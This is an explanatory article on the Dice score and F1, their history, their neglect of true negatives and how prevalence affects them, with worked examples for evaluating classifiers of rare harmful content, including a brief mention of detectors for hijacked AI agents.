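# The Dice score, true negatives and the evaluation of classifiers for rare harmful content

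## What is the Dice score, and why is it the same as F1?

The Dice score measures how much two sets overlap, from 0 when they have no members in common to 1 when they are identical. Ecologists introduced it in the first half of the twentieth century to compare species and the places where they live. Machine learning researchers use the same quantity, mostly under the name F1, to evaluate classifiers. They compare the set of items that belong to a class with the set that the classifier assigned to it. Medical imaging researchers still use the older name when they compare a region outlined by software with a reference outline.

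A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, a response, an image or a whole conversation as harmful (positive) or harmless (negative). Companies run these models alongside chatbots and on social platforms, and use the label to block an item, send it to a human reviewer or log it. The model usually produces a score, which then has to be turned into a label. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) describes the standard arrangement, in which an item is labelled positive if its score is above a chosen threshold and negative otherwise. A fixed threshold suits a chatbot because messages keep arriving and each can be labelled using only its own score, whereas ranking all the items and flagging the top one per cent requires a complete set. A lower threshold catches more of the harmful items and usually flags more of the harmless ones too, so an F1 score describes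 a model at one particular threshold.

### The four-cell table

To score a classifier, evaluators need a test set with reference labels, which are the human or machine judgements they treat as correct. Each item falls into one of four categories, depending on its reference label and the classifier's prediction.

Suppose a service handles one million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful messages and flags 1% of the harmless ones.

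| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | True positives (TP): 900 | False negatives (FN): 100 | 1,000 |
| **Harmless** | False positives (FP): 9,990 | True negatives (TN): 989,010 | 999,000 |
| **Total** | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

All the usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (π) | Share of all items that are harmful | (TP+FN)/(TP+FP+FN+TN) | 0.001 |
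| Recall, or true-positive rate | Share of harmful items that the classifier flags | TP/(TP+FN) | 0.900 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of harmless items that the classifier flags | FP/(FP+TN) | 0.010 |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are harmful | TP/(TP+FP) | 0.083 |
| Accuracy | Share of all items that the classifier labels correctly | (TP+TN)/(TP+FP+FN+TN) | 0.990 |
| F1 (Dice score) | Overlap of the harmful and the flagged items | 2TP/(2TP+FP+FN) | 0.151 |

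The six numbers give very different impressions of one classifier. Recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.01 look good, but a reviewer who opened every flagged message would read about eleven harmless ones for each harmful one. This is because the classifier flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless messages, or 9,990, and 90% of the 1,000 harmful ones, or 900.

Accuracy is the most familiar measure in the table but the least useful for this job, because it ranks a program that flags nothing above the working classifier. Such a program misses all 1,000 harmful messages but gets the other 999,000 right, so its accuracy is 0.999. The classifier makes 10,090 errors, so its accuracy is only 0.990.

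Accuracy counts a missed threat and a needless flag as one error each, and when harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, nearly all the decisions it counts are about harmless messages. Christen and colleagues point out that when the uninteresting class is very large, correct decisions about that class dominate the error rate (1 minus accuracy), which makes it a poor guide to whether the classifier is useful. F1 ranks the two programs in the order most people would expect. The program that flags nothing has no true positives and scores 0, while the one that catches 900 harmful messages scores 0.151.

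This practical case for using F1 with rare classes is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the replacement should have this particular formula. Christen and colleagues found that many papers give no reason for choosing the measure, or cite only its use in earlier work in the field. The formula's history provides some of the explanation.

### From species lists to search engines

*k-Adic Similarity Coefficients for Binary (Presence/Absence) Data* (Warrens, 2009) describes two "association indices" that the ecologist Lee Dice proposed in 1945 to measure how strongly two species tend to occur together. Let *a* be the number of places where both species occur, *b* the number where only the first occurs and *c* the number where only the second occurs. The first index, a/(a+b), is the share of the first species' places where the second also occurs. The second index, a/(a+c), is the share of the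 second species' places where the first also occurs.

The two indices can differ a great deal. For example, a rare plant may grow only under a common tree, while most of the trees do not have the plant beneath them. For studies that needed a figure that did not depend on which species was the base, Dice added a "coincidence index", 2a/(2a+b+c), whose value lies between the other two. If we replace the places where the first species lives with harmful messages, and the places where the second lives with flagged messages, Dice's association indices become recall and precision, and his coincidence index becomes F1.

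Others wrote the formula down before Dice. Warrens credits Gleason with it in 1920 and lists Czekanowski (1932) as another source, and several later authors arrived at it independently. The best known is the Danish botanist Thorvald Sørensen, whose name is often paired with Dice's. In 1948 he compared sites by the plants growing on them. *Adaptation of Sorensen's K (1948) for Estimating Unit Affinities in Prairie Vegetation* (Looman and Campbell, 1960) describes his "quotient of similarity" as twice the number of shared species divided by the sum of the two sites' species counts, times 100. Two sites with 40 species each, 25 of them in common, score 62.5.

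Sørensen sorted 50 plant lists from Denmark into groups by fixed cut-offs, beginning with pairs that scored 50 or more. Looman and Campbell, who had 775 lists from the Saskatchewan prairie to classify, thought such cut-offs were arbitrary. They gave the example of two sites with 20 species each and ten in common, which gives a score of 50. That overlap was not statistically significant in a study covering 75 species in all, but it was clearly significant in one covering 200. The score was 50 in both cases because the formula leaves out species absent from both sites. So ecologists had noticed by 1960 that a Dice score is hard to interpret without knowing how many items are in neither set, and F1 has the same problem.

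The measure entered computing through document retrieval, the study of how to find the right papers in a large collection. The standard reference is van Rijsbergen (1979), the chapter *Evaluation* in his textbook *Information Retrieval*. He starts from the same four cells, with relevant documents in place of harmful messages and retrieved documents in place of flagged ones. From these he derives precision, recall, "fallout" (the false-positive rate) and "generality" (prevalence).

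Van Rijsbergen used a single number to measure how badly the relevant set A and the retrieved set B fail to match. He counted the documents in only one of the sets and divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. He called this E, for effectiveness, although lower values are better. In the message example, there are 10,090 errors and the sizes add up to 1,000 + 10,890 = 11,890, so E is 0.849. Subtracting that from 1 gives 0.151, which is F1. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, therefore calls E a reinvention of Dice's measure. Van Rijsbergen did not think this comparison of sets was enough to justify the formula, and went on to derive a more general version that lets a user give recall more or less weight than precision.

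The name F1 came later, and by mistake. In 1992 the fourth Message Understanding Conference (MUC-4) ran a competition for programs that extract facts about terrorist incidents from text. Its organisers wanted to rank the entrants, but raising either recall or precision tends to lower the other. Chinchor, in *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics*, therefore combined the two with what she called "van Rijsbergen's F-measure". Van Rijsbergen's book does contain a function F, but it is a different one. Christen and colleagues quote a 2007 note by Sasaki, who had heard from the researcher David Lewis that the conference picked up the letter by accident. The 1 in F1 is the value of the weighting parameter, β, that gives precision and recall equal importance.

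MUC-4's scoring reports also included fallout, but Chinchor remarks that the analyses of the results rarely used it. Powers credits MUC and TREC, a long-running series of retrieval competitions, with popularizing the F-measure, and from there it spread to language processing and general machine learning.

### Three formulas for one quantity

F1 is the same as the Dice score, which measures the overlap between two sets, although textbooks usually define F1 as the harmonic mean of precision and recall. To see why, let A be the set of harmful items and B the set of flagged items, and write |A| for the number of items in A. Then A and B have TP items in common, |A| = TP + FN, and |B| = TP + FP.

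Set overlap:

2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|) = 2TP / ((TP + FN) + (TP + FP)) = **2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)**

Harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

2 / (1/P + 1/R) = 2 / ((TP + FP)/TP + (TP + FN)/TP) = **2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)**

The second line divides by zero when there are no true positives. The count formula gives 0 in that case, as long as the classifier has made at least one error.

The harmonic mean appears because precision and recall have the same numerator, TP, and different denominators, which are the sizes of the two sets. Averaging their reciprocals averages the two sizes and divides the result by TP. F1 is the reciprocal of that average, so it equals the overlap (TP) divided by the average size of the two sets, here 900 / 5,945.

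The harmonic mean of two unequal numbers is closer to the smaller one and never more than twice it. In the example, precision is 0.083 and recall is 0.90. Their ordinary average is 0.491, which is too high for a classifier whose flags are mostly wrong, whereas F1 is 0.151. A system with 50% recall and 50% precision gets an F1 of 0.50, while one with 20% recall and 80% precision gets 0.32, although the two pairs have the same sum. Chinchor called this "exactly what we want from a single measure".

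Christen and colleagues are less convinced, because the geometric mean (the square root of precision times recall) also favours balanced pairs. They find no compelling reason to prefer either mean. The choice affects the reported score, since the geometric mean in the message example is 0.273, nearly double the F1. They also object that F1 cannot be interpreted as a probability. Precision estimates the chance that a flagged item is harmful, and recall estimates the chance that a harmful item gets flagged, but their average does not estimate any such chance.

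If we put the list of harmful messages and the list of flagged messages one after the other, we get 11,890 entries, with messages on both lists counted twice. F1 is the probability that an entry picked at random is a message that appears on both lists. Nobody running a moderation service has a reason to draw messages this way. Powers makes a similar complaint that F-measure results refer to a "fictitious intermediate distribution", part reference labels and part classifier output.

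### The Jaccard index

A close relative of the Dice score often appears beside it, especially in work on images, under the name "intersection over union". The botanist Paul Jaccard used it in a 1912 study of Alpine plants, dividing the number of species common to two districts by the number found in either. For a classifier it is

J = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

J is the share of harmful or flagged items that are both, which in the example is 900 out of 10,990, or 0.082. Because J is easier to interpret than F1, Hand, Christen and a colleague have proposed it as a replacement, under the name F*.

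Either number determines the other:

J = F1 / (2 − F1).

J is lower than F1 except at 0 and 1, where they are equal. An F1 of 0.80 corresponds to a J of 0.67, and an F1 of 0.50 to a J of 0.33. Near zero, J is about half of F1. *Accuracy Measures for the Comparison of Classifiers* (2012) describes the relation as linear, but these values show that it is a curve. J always rises with F1, so the two measures rank any classifiers in the same order on a single test set.

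Mean F1 and mean Jaccard over several test sets can rank two classifiers differently. If one classifier has F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.50 on two test sets and another has 0.71 on both, the second has the higher mean F1, 0.71 to 0.70. But the first has the higher mean Jaccard value, 0.58 to 0.55.

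## Why does the formula leave out true negatives, and what is lost?

Ecologists leave shared absences out of their similarity measures because a researcher can add as many as they like. Suppose a botanist wants to know how often two meadow plants grow together. Most places have neither plant, so surveying a hundred more sites in swamps and city centres would add a hundred shared absences but no information about meadow plants. In *The MCC Approaches the Geometric Mean of Precision and Recall*, Crall (2026) cites this argument from the ecological literature, where such sites are called "double zeros".

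In some other fields, nobody can count the shared absences. Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, gives the example of two web searches. We can count the pages that both searches found and the pages that only one found, but the number that neither found depends on the size of the internet, which nobody knows. Even in a short document, if two people each mark the passages they think important, the number of passages that neither marked depends on where one possible passage stops and the next begins. Crall describes the same difficulty in object detection, where software draws boxes around the objects in a picture. A true negative is any box that the software could have drawn around nothing but didn't, and the number of such boxes has no natural limit.

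In record matching, true negatives can be counted but are of no interest to someone merging two lists. Comparing two lists of 10,000 people produces 100 million pairs of records, of which at most 10,000 are matches if nobody appears twice on a list. The rest are pairs of different people. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in the paper that introduced F*, name record matching, document retrieval and fraud detection among the fields where a measure can reasonably leave out true negatives. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) explain in *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* that, in retrieval, leaving them out stops the vast number of irrelevant documents that a system correctly ignored from inflating its score.

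These reasons apply only partly to safety classifiers. True negatives are easy to count on a labelled test set, and the message example has 989,010 of them. They matter to the people who sent the messages, because each is a harmless message that the service delivered.

The worry about inflated scores does apply here. Suppose the evaluators add a million trivial greetings to the test set and the classifier lets them all through. The classifier is no better than before at telling harmful messages from harmless ones, and its F1 stays at 0.151, but its false-positive rate halves from 1% to 0.5% and its accuracy rises from 0.990 to 0.995.

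### On one test set and across several

People often say that F1 ignores true negatives. This is right about comparisons between different test sets but wrong about comparisons on a single one. A test set contains a fixed number of harmful items, H, and a fixed number of harmless items, L. The classifier either flags a harmless item or lets it through, so FP = L − TN. In the same way, FN = H − TP. Substituting both into the formula gives

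F1 = 2TP / (H + TP + L − TN).

True negatives now appear in the formula, and F1 rises with them as long as there are some true positives. If the classifier in the message example flagged another 1,000 harmless messages, TN would fall to 988,010 and F1 from 0.151 to 0.140. F1 therefore penalises false alarms when a developer compares two classifiers on the same test set.

Powers discusses a stronger version of this defence, which holds that the F-measure takes account of true negatives because anyone who knows the class sizes can work them out. This works in the message example if we know both precision and recall. Recall of 0.90 on 1,000 harmful messages means 900 true positives. Precision of 0.083 (more exactly, 900/10,890) then means 9,990 false positives, so the other 989,010 harmless messages are true negatives. Powers points out that the method fails when there are no true positives,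 because precision and F1 are then 0 whether the classifier raised one false alarm or half a million.

The defence also fails when the number of harmless items differs between two test sets or two services. Suppose two services each receive 100 harmful messages. In both, the classifier catches 90 of them, misses 10 and wrongly flags 90 harmless messages, so both have the same F1 of 180/280, or 0.643. The first service has 810 true negatives, so its classifier flags 10% of harmless messages. The second has 899,910, so its false-positive rate is 0.01%, a thousand times lower.

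Whether the equal scores are fair depends on whose experience we want to measure. A reviewer at either service opens 180 messages and finds that half are harmful, so the two classifiers are equally good for reviewers. Users would see a large difference, because the first classifier stops one harmless message in ten and the second stops one in ten thousand. The second is also much better at distinguishing harmful messages from harmless ones. If the second service switched to a classifier that flags one harmless message in ten, its reviewers would face 90,000 false alarms instead of 90.

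### Swapping the two classes

F1 also depends on which class the evaluators call positive. In the message example "harmful" is the positive class and F1 is 0.151. If we make "harmless" the positive class, the 989,010 true negatives become true positives, and the two kinds of error trade places:

F1 (harmless) = 2 × 989,010 / (2 × 989,010 + 100 + 9,990) = 0.995.

Both calculations use the same classifier decisions. Like accuracy, the second score is high because nearly all the messages are harmless.

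Powers came across this problem in programs that label each word in a text as a noun, verb or other part of speech. In his example, "water" is a noun about 90% of the time. A program that always labels it a noun has perfect recall and 90% precision for nouns, which gives an F1 of 0.95, but its F1 for verbs is 0. He reports that developers commonly raised their F-scores by making their systems guess this way, so a better system could score lower.

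Some researchers calculate F1 for each class and average the two. In the message example, the ordinary average is 0.573, although the F1 score for the harmful class is 0.15. The average shows neither how well the classifier handles harmless messages nor how poor its precision is on harmful ones. Hand, Christen and Ziyad list this average along with a "symmetric F", which is the harmonic mean of the two scores and would be 0.263 here. Readers therefore need to know which version of F1 a paper reports.

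### Samples with nothing to find

When harmful messages are rare, a random sample may contain none. At a prevalence of 0.001, this has a 37% chance of happening in a sample of 1,000 messages. TP and FN are then both 0, and the formula becomes 0/FP. If the classifier correctly flags nothing, F1 is 0/0, which is undefined. If it flags anything, F1 is 0, whether it flags one message or all 1,000.

Researchers in medical imaging have dealt with this problem for years, because they often calculate a Dice score for each scan and some patients have no tumour to outline. Their conventions differ. *No New-Net* (2018) reports that the BraTS contest for outlining brain tumours gave a score of 1 if a type of tissue was absent from both the reference and the prediction, and 0 if the software marked even one voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of an absent tissue. The paper describes tuning a post-processing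 threshold to get the best average under this rule. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (2026) also gives 0 for a false alarm on an empty scan, but drops the scan from the average if both outlines are empty.

Software packages also differ in how they score two empty outlines. *MeshMetrics* (2025) compared several tools and found that some return a perfect score, while Google DeepMind's returns "not a number".

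The convention for scoring empty samples can change a result more than an improvement in the classifier would. Suppose a classifier has an F1 of 0.60 on each of six samples and correctly flags nothing in four others that contain no harmful items. Its average F1 is 0.76 if the empty samples count as 1, 0.60 if the evaluators leave them out, and 0.36 if the software records 0/0 as 0.

Hartmann, Schmid and colleagues (2023) bring true negatives back for these cases. In *MISM*, they use the Dice score when the reference contains something to find and a weighted specificity when it doesn't. Specificity is the share of negatives that the software leaves unmarked, or 1 minus the false-positive rate. In their example, the software wrongly marks 5,000 of 60,000 background pixels, which gives a specificity of 0.92. They consider this too generous, so they give false positives nine times the weight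 of true negatives and get 0.55. The weight is a judgement, and they say early experience points to a different value.

A simpler solution is to report a separate measure of false alarms. *USE-Evaluator* (2022) lists the correct handling of empty references as a separate requirement. *AutoPET Challenge III* (2024) describes a contest for software that outlines cancer lesions in whole-body scans. Half of each entrant's ranking was based on the Dice score, a quarter on the volume of missed lesions and a quarter on the volume of falsely marked ones. The falsely marked volume has a sensible value for a healthy patient, just as the false-positive rate does for a sample of harmless messages.

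### What happens as true negatives grow

An obvious remedy for these problems is to use a measure that includes true negatives. The two usual candidates are Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Kappa is the amount by which accuracy exceeds the level expected by chance, divided by the largest possible excess. MCC is the ordinary correlation between the reference labels and the predictions, with both written as 0s and 1s. Both measures equal 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance, and neither depends on which class is called positive.

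Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, show that the two are averages of the same pair of quantities. Call these A and B:

A = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / ((TP + FN)(FN + TN))

B = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / ((TP + FP)(FP + TN))

Kappa is the harmonic mean of A and B, and for any classifier that beats chance, MCC is their geometric mean. Some algebra makes the meaning of A and B clearer. If R is recall, P is precision, π is prevalence and f is the share of all items that the classifier flags, then

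A = (R − f) / (1 − f)  and  B = (P − π) / (1 − π).

A program that flagged items at random, at the same rate as the classifier, would have an expected recall of f and an expected precision of π. A and B are therefore recall and precision corrected for chance.

Now let TN grow while the other three counts stay the same. The flagged share f and the prevalence π both shrink towards 0, so A approaches recall and B approaches precision. It follows that

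**kappa → harmonic mean of precision and recall = F1**

**MCC → geometric mean of precision and recall = √(P·R).**

Evans demonstrates the first limit with numbers. With 227 true positives and 81 errors, F1 is 0.849. Kappa is 0.675 when there are 192 true negatives, but it rises towards 0.849 as Evans increases their number to almost 40,000. Crall gives a full proof of the second limit, including a computer-checked version, and notes that ecologists had already observed it under other names.

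In the message example, f is 0.011 and π is 0.001, so chance contributes very little. A is 0.899, compared with a recall of 0.900, and B is 0.082, compared with a precision of 0.083. Kappa is 0.150 and F1 is 0.151. MCC is 0.271 and the geometric mean of precision and recall is 0.273.

The next table shows how the measures change for a classifier with 90 true positives, 90 false positives and 10 false negatives. The last two rows are the two services compared earlier.

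| True negatives | Prevalence | False-positive rate | F1 | Kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 100% | 0.643 | −0.105 | −0.224 |
| 90 | 36% | 50% | 0.643 | 0.340 | 0.400 |
| 810 | 10% | 10% | 0.643 | 0.590 | 0.625 |
| 899,910 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.671 |

Kappa and MCC show that the classifier in the first row, which flags every harmless item, is worse than the others, while F1 is the same for all of them. But most of the change in both measures happens before harmful items become rare. Between the last two rows, the false-positive rate falls by a factor of a thousand but MCC rises by only 0.046, so switching from F1 to MCC would do little to tell the two services apart.

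The limits apply when evaluators add only harmless items that the classifier labels correctly. Ordinary traffic also adds false alarms, which lower precision and therefore all three scores.

### A flaw or a property?

Powers lists the neglect of true negatives among seven flaws in the F-measure. He rejects the idea that it could ever be the best choice, writing that "there is always something better". Hand, Christen and Ziyad reply that ignoring negative examples is a property of the measure that may or may not suit a study's purpose. They mark in a table which measures use all four cells of the confusion matrix, and stress that using all four is neither good nor bad in itself.

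The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Powers accepts that the F-measure is "not unreasonable" for someone interested in only one class, and that irrelevant documents do not concern people who search for relevant ones. Hand, Christen and Ziyad complain that researchers often apply the F-measure to problems far from the retrieval problems it was made for. They differ mainly over whether a measure can be bad in general or only bad for a purpose, and I think Hand, Christen and Ziyad have the better argument. The padded test set supports them, because leaving out true negatives protected the score from a change unrelated to the classifier's ability.

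Developers of safety classifiers must still decide what their classifier is for. Hand, Christen and Kirielle contrast fraud detection, where the number of unflagged legitimate transactions may be huge and of little interest, with medical diagnosis, where correct decisions about healthy people can matter too. A classifier that only selects messages for human review resembles fraud detection, while one that blocks messages automatically is more like medical diagnosis, because every false alarm blocks a user who did nothing wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of such users who are blocked.

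Chicco and Jurman (2020) make the fullest case for a replacement in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*. They recommend MCC because it is high only when the classifier gets most of the positives and most of the negatives right. In one of their examples, with 91 sick patients and 9 healthy ones, the classifier identifies 90 of the sick but calls all 9 healthy people sick. F1 is 0.95, while MCC is −0.03. In another, with 50 sick patients and 50 healthy ones, the classifier recognises 47 of the sick but only 5 of the healthy. F1 is 0.66, while MCC is 0.07.

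They found a milder version of the same effect in real data on 62 people, 40 of whom had colon cancer. Of the five methods they tried, the one with the highest F1 (0.87) correctly identified 52% of the healthy people. The method with the highest MCC had a lower F1 (0.81) but identified 69% of them.

In all these examples at least half of the people are positive. Chicco and Jurman also constructed two cases in which positives are rare, and they count F1 as informative in both. With ten sick people among 100 and a classifier that calls nearly everyone sick, F1 is 0.17 and MCC is −0.19. With 11 sick people, nine of whom the classifier misses, F1 is 0.29 and MCC is 0.31. Their conclusion that F1 misleads on imbalanced data is therefore too broad. F1 can mislead on a test set that evaluators have filled with harmful items, but the danger is small on one that resembles live traffic.

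MCC doesn't solve the problem of empty samples either. If a sample has no harmful items and the classifier flags some items but not all, the formula for MCC gives 0/0. Chicco and Jurman propose setting it to 0, which again makes one false alarm as bad as hundreds. Kappa can rise when a classifier gets worse, as Delgado and Tibau show with classifiers that do worse than chance. With ten each of true positives, false positives and true negatives, increasing the number of missed positives from 40 to 1,000 raises kappa from −0.21 to −0.02, while MCC falls from −0.30 to −0.49.

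Powers prefers "informedness", which is recall minus the false-positive rate. It accounts for the harmless class, however large that class is, and would give the two services 0.80 and 0.90. But it overrates classifiers for rare events. The classifier in the message example scores 0.89, even though eleven of every twelve messages it flags are harmless.

Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, warn about balanced accuracy, a rescaled version of informedness. In their example, a model finds 15 of 20 positives among 100,000 items and raises 4,980 false alarms. Its balanced accuracy is 0.85, but its MCC is 0.05. They don't report F1 for this case, but it would be 0.006.

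No single number can avoid this kind of loss. As Hand, Christen and Ziyad point out, once the class sizes are fixed, two counts in the table can still vary independently, and any one score has to merge them. F1 and the false-positive rate together are enough to recover both. The number of false positives is FPR × L, and the number of true positives is then

TP = F1 × (H + FP) / (2 − F1).

For the message example, this gives 9,990 false positives and 900 true positives. So if a developer publishes F1, the false-positive rate and the two class sizes, readers can calculate the whole table, including the true negatives.

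## What happens to F1 when harmful items become rare?

F1 falls when harmful messages become a smaller share of a service's traffic, even if the classifier stays the same. Each harmless message has a small chance of triggering a false alarm, so the classifier raises more false alarms for each harmful message it catches when harmless messages make up more of the traffic. Recall and the false-positive rate don't change, because each is calculated from only one class. F1 depends on the proportions of the two classes because it combines counts from both.

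### F1 as a function of prevalence

Suppose a service handles N messages and a share π of them are harmful. A classifier with recall R and false-positive rate FPR then produces

TP = R·π·N, FN = (1 − R)·π·N, FP = FPR·(1 − π)·N.

Putting these into 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) and dividing the top and bottom by πN gives

**F1 = 2R / (1 + R + FPR·(1 − π)/π).**

Each term is now a count per harmful message. The fraction (1 − π)/π is the number of harmless messages for each harmful one, which is 1 on a balanced test set and 999 at a prevalence of 0.1%. Multiplying it by FPR gives the false alarms per harmful message. The R in the denominator is the number of correct flags per harmful message, and the 1 is the harmful message itself. Equivalent formulas appear in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) and *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent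 Evaluation* (2024).

The next table applies the formula to the classifier from the message example, with recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.01.

| Prevalence | Harmless messages per harmful one | False alarms per harmful message | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.989 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.09 | 0.909 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.99 | 0.476 | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 9.99 | 0.083 | 0.15 |
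| 0.01% | 9,999 | 99.99 | 0.009 | 0.018 |

As harmful messages become rarer, F1 stays close to its ceiling of 2R/(1 + R), which is 0.947 here, as long as false alarms are few compared with harmful messages. It drops to half of that ceiling at a prevalence of about 0.5%, roughly half the false-positive rate. As prevalence falls further, the false-alarm term outweighs the others and F1 approaches 2Rπ/FPR, so a tenfold fall in prevalence cuts F1 almost tenfold. To score 0.80 at a prevalence of 0.1% with the same recall, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.035%, nearly thirty times lower than its current rate.

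Kappa and MCC fall in much the same way. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, calculated all three scores for a weaker classifier with recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. When prevalence dropped from 50% to 0.1%, F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.016, kappa from 0.70 to 0.014 and MCC from 0.70 to 0.07.

These are calculations, but *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) reports a test on real data from outside content moderation. The paper examines a program that scans stock-index futures prices for sudden moves and treats each one as the moment of an official economic announcement. The researchers could check every detection against the official release dates. They ran the program on three lists of candidate dates. Its precision was 1.00 on the list where all the dates were genuine announcements, 0.91 where 82% were and 0.18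 where 10.5% were.

Averaging the first two results would have led to a prediction of 0.955 for the third list, while the standard formula for precision, πR/(πR + (1 − π)·FPR), gives 0.177. Huang and colleagues add that a trial at high prevalence is "close to no evidence" about performance at low prevalence. A program cannot raise a false alarm on a list that contains only genuine announcements, so its false-positive rate cannot be measured there.

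### When the two rates change as well

The formula changes π while holding recall and the false-positive rate fixed. This is reasonable if the threshold stays the same and the new traffic contains the same kinds of harmful and harmless items, but in a different ratio of harmful to harmless. Live traffic may also differ from a test set in other ways.

F1 also depends on the mix of harmless items, which matters especially for safety classifiers. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested programs that look for signs that an attacker has taken control of an AI agent by planting instructions in material the agent reads. One detector, with a recall of 0.77, flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks. If 2% of sessions are attacks, its F1 is 0.20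 when all the harmless sessions are ordinary, 0.07 when all of them are hard negatives, and 0.14 with the test set's mixture, in which 27% of the harmless sessions were hard negatives.

So a developer who knows the prevalence of harm exactly can still mispredict F1 by a factor of two or three. The direction of the error depends on the test set. The detector's false-positive rate is higher on a test set full of borderline cases than on everyday traffic, which makes the predicted F1 too low, while a test set full of small talk makes it too high. Either error is small compared with the effect of prevalence. On Abbasi and colleagues' test set, which was half attacks, the same detector's F1 would be 0.79.

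Medical researchers call such changes in a test's accuracy between populations the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point by which prevalence rose. One explanation is that many diseases are matters of degree. In a population where high blood pressure is common, many of the people without it are just below the cut-off, and a test is more likely to misclassify them. If harmful content behaves the same way, the false-positive rate will be somewhat lower where harm is rare, and F1 will fall less steeply than the table suggests. But the article also describes an exercise test for heart disease whose ratio of recall to false-positive rate was 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in those with higher pressure. A change in the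 people tested can therefore greatly alter a test's accuracy even if prevalence is the same.

Developers can also change the rates deliberately, by retraining the classifier or raising its threshold when they expect little harmful content. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* argues that F1 still falls if recall and the false-positive rate both decline with prevalence. This is likely but not certain, since a large enough cut in false alarms would make up for the lower recall.

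### Re-scoring a test set at another prevalence

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, recommend keeping every test item, measuring the two rates as precisely as possible and using the formula to calculate precision or F1 at the prevalence of interest. They advise against discarding items to make the test set match the prevalence of harm in developers' traffic, when that prevalence is known.

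They tested both approaches on an image classifier that looked for agama lizards, which appeared in one in a thousand of the 50,000 images in the set. To estimate its precision at a prevalence of 1%, they either adjusted the results from the full set or discarded other pictures at random until agamas made up 1% of the set. They repeated the discarding 30 times, and the precision-recall curves varied considerably, although each used 5,000 images. In an earlier version of their study, Abbasi and colleagues also discarded attacks to reach a prevalence of 2%, and the margin of error for one detector was about two and a half times as wide as with the formula.

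The formula still needs a good estimate of the false-positive rate. Brabec and colleagues give the example of a classifier that flags one harmless item in a thousand. A test set with 10,000 harmless items would produce about ten false alarms, so a few more or fewer by chance would change the estimated rate substantially. The problem is worse for enriched test sets, which have a much larger share of harmful items than live traffic and often contain few harmless ones.

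Medical imaging researchers have applied the same adjustment to the Dice score. In *Tackling Bias in the Dice Similarity Coefficient*, Raina, Molchanova and colleagues (2023) used software to outline brain lesions in scans of people with multiple sclerosis. The software's average Dice score was 0.50 on the 30 scans with the least lesion tissue and 0.65 on the 29 scans with the most. The researchers then weighted false positives according to how much lesion tissue each scan contained, which amounts to calculating every scan's Dice score as if its prevalence were 0.1%. The averages became 0.58 and 0.62, so most of the original gap came from prevalence rather than the quality of the outlines.

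### The score for flagging everything

A program that flags every item has recall of 1 and a false-positive rate of 1. The formula then simplifies to the always-flag baseline,

**F1 = 2π / (1 + π).**

| Prevalence | Always-flag baseline |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 |

No strategy that ignores the content of the items has a higher expected F1 than flagging everything. If a program flags a random share f of the items, its expected precision is π, the share of items that are harmful, and its expected recall is f. Its expected F1 is therefore 2πf/(π + f), which rises with f until the program flags everything. On a balanced test set, deciding by coin toss gives an F1 of about 0.50, while flagging everything gives 0.67. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that flagging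 everything is the best strategy for a model that gives every item the same score. van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022) derived this result again in *The Dutch Draw*, which works out a similar no-skill baseline for most of the common measures and recommends that researchers compare every new model with it.

Real models can score below this baseline. Van de Bijl and colleagues trained five standard algorithms to predict heart disease from a data set in which 139 of 303 patients had it, so the baseline was 0.63. A decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method scored lower. The test set had only about 30 patients, so another random split might have given a different result, but without the baseline a reader would have no reason to suspect a problem with either model.

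From the counts in Huang and colleagues' study, the price-scanning program's F1 works out to about 0.95 on the list where every date had a genuine announcement, 0.78 on the list where 82% did, and 0.29 on the list where 10.5% did. Flagging every date would score 1.00, 0.90 and 0.19. The program therefore did better than flagging everything only on the list where its F1 was lowest.

An F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set is thus no evidence of skill, although it doesn't rule skill out. A baseline that flags everything scores 0.67, but so does a classifier that catches half of the harmful items and never raises a false alarm. If harmful items become rare, this classifier's F1 stays at 0.67 because it still raises no false alarms, while the baseline's falls towards zero, reaching 0.002 at 0.1% prevalence.

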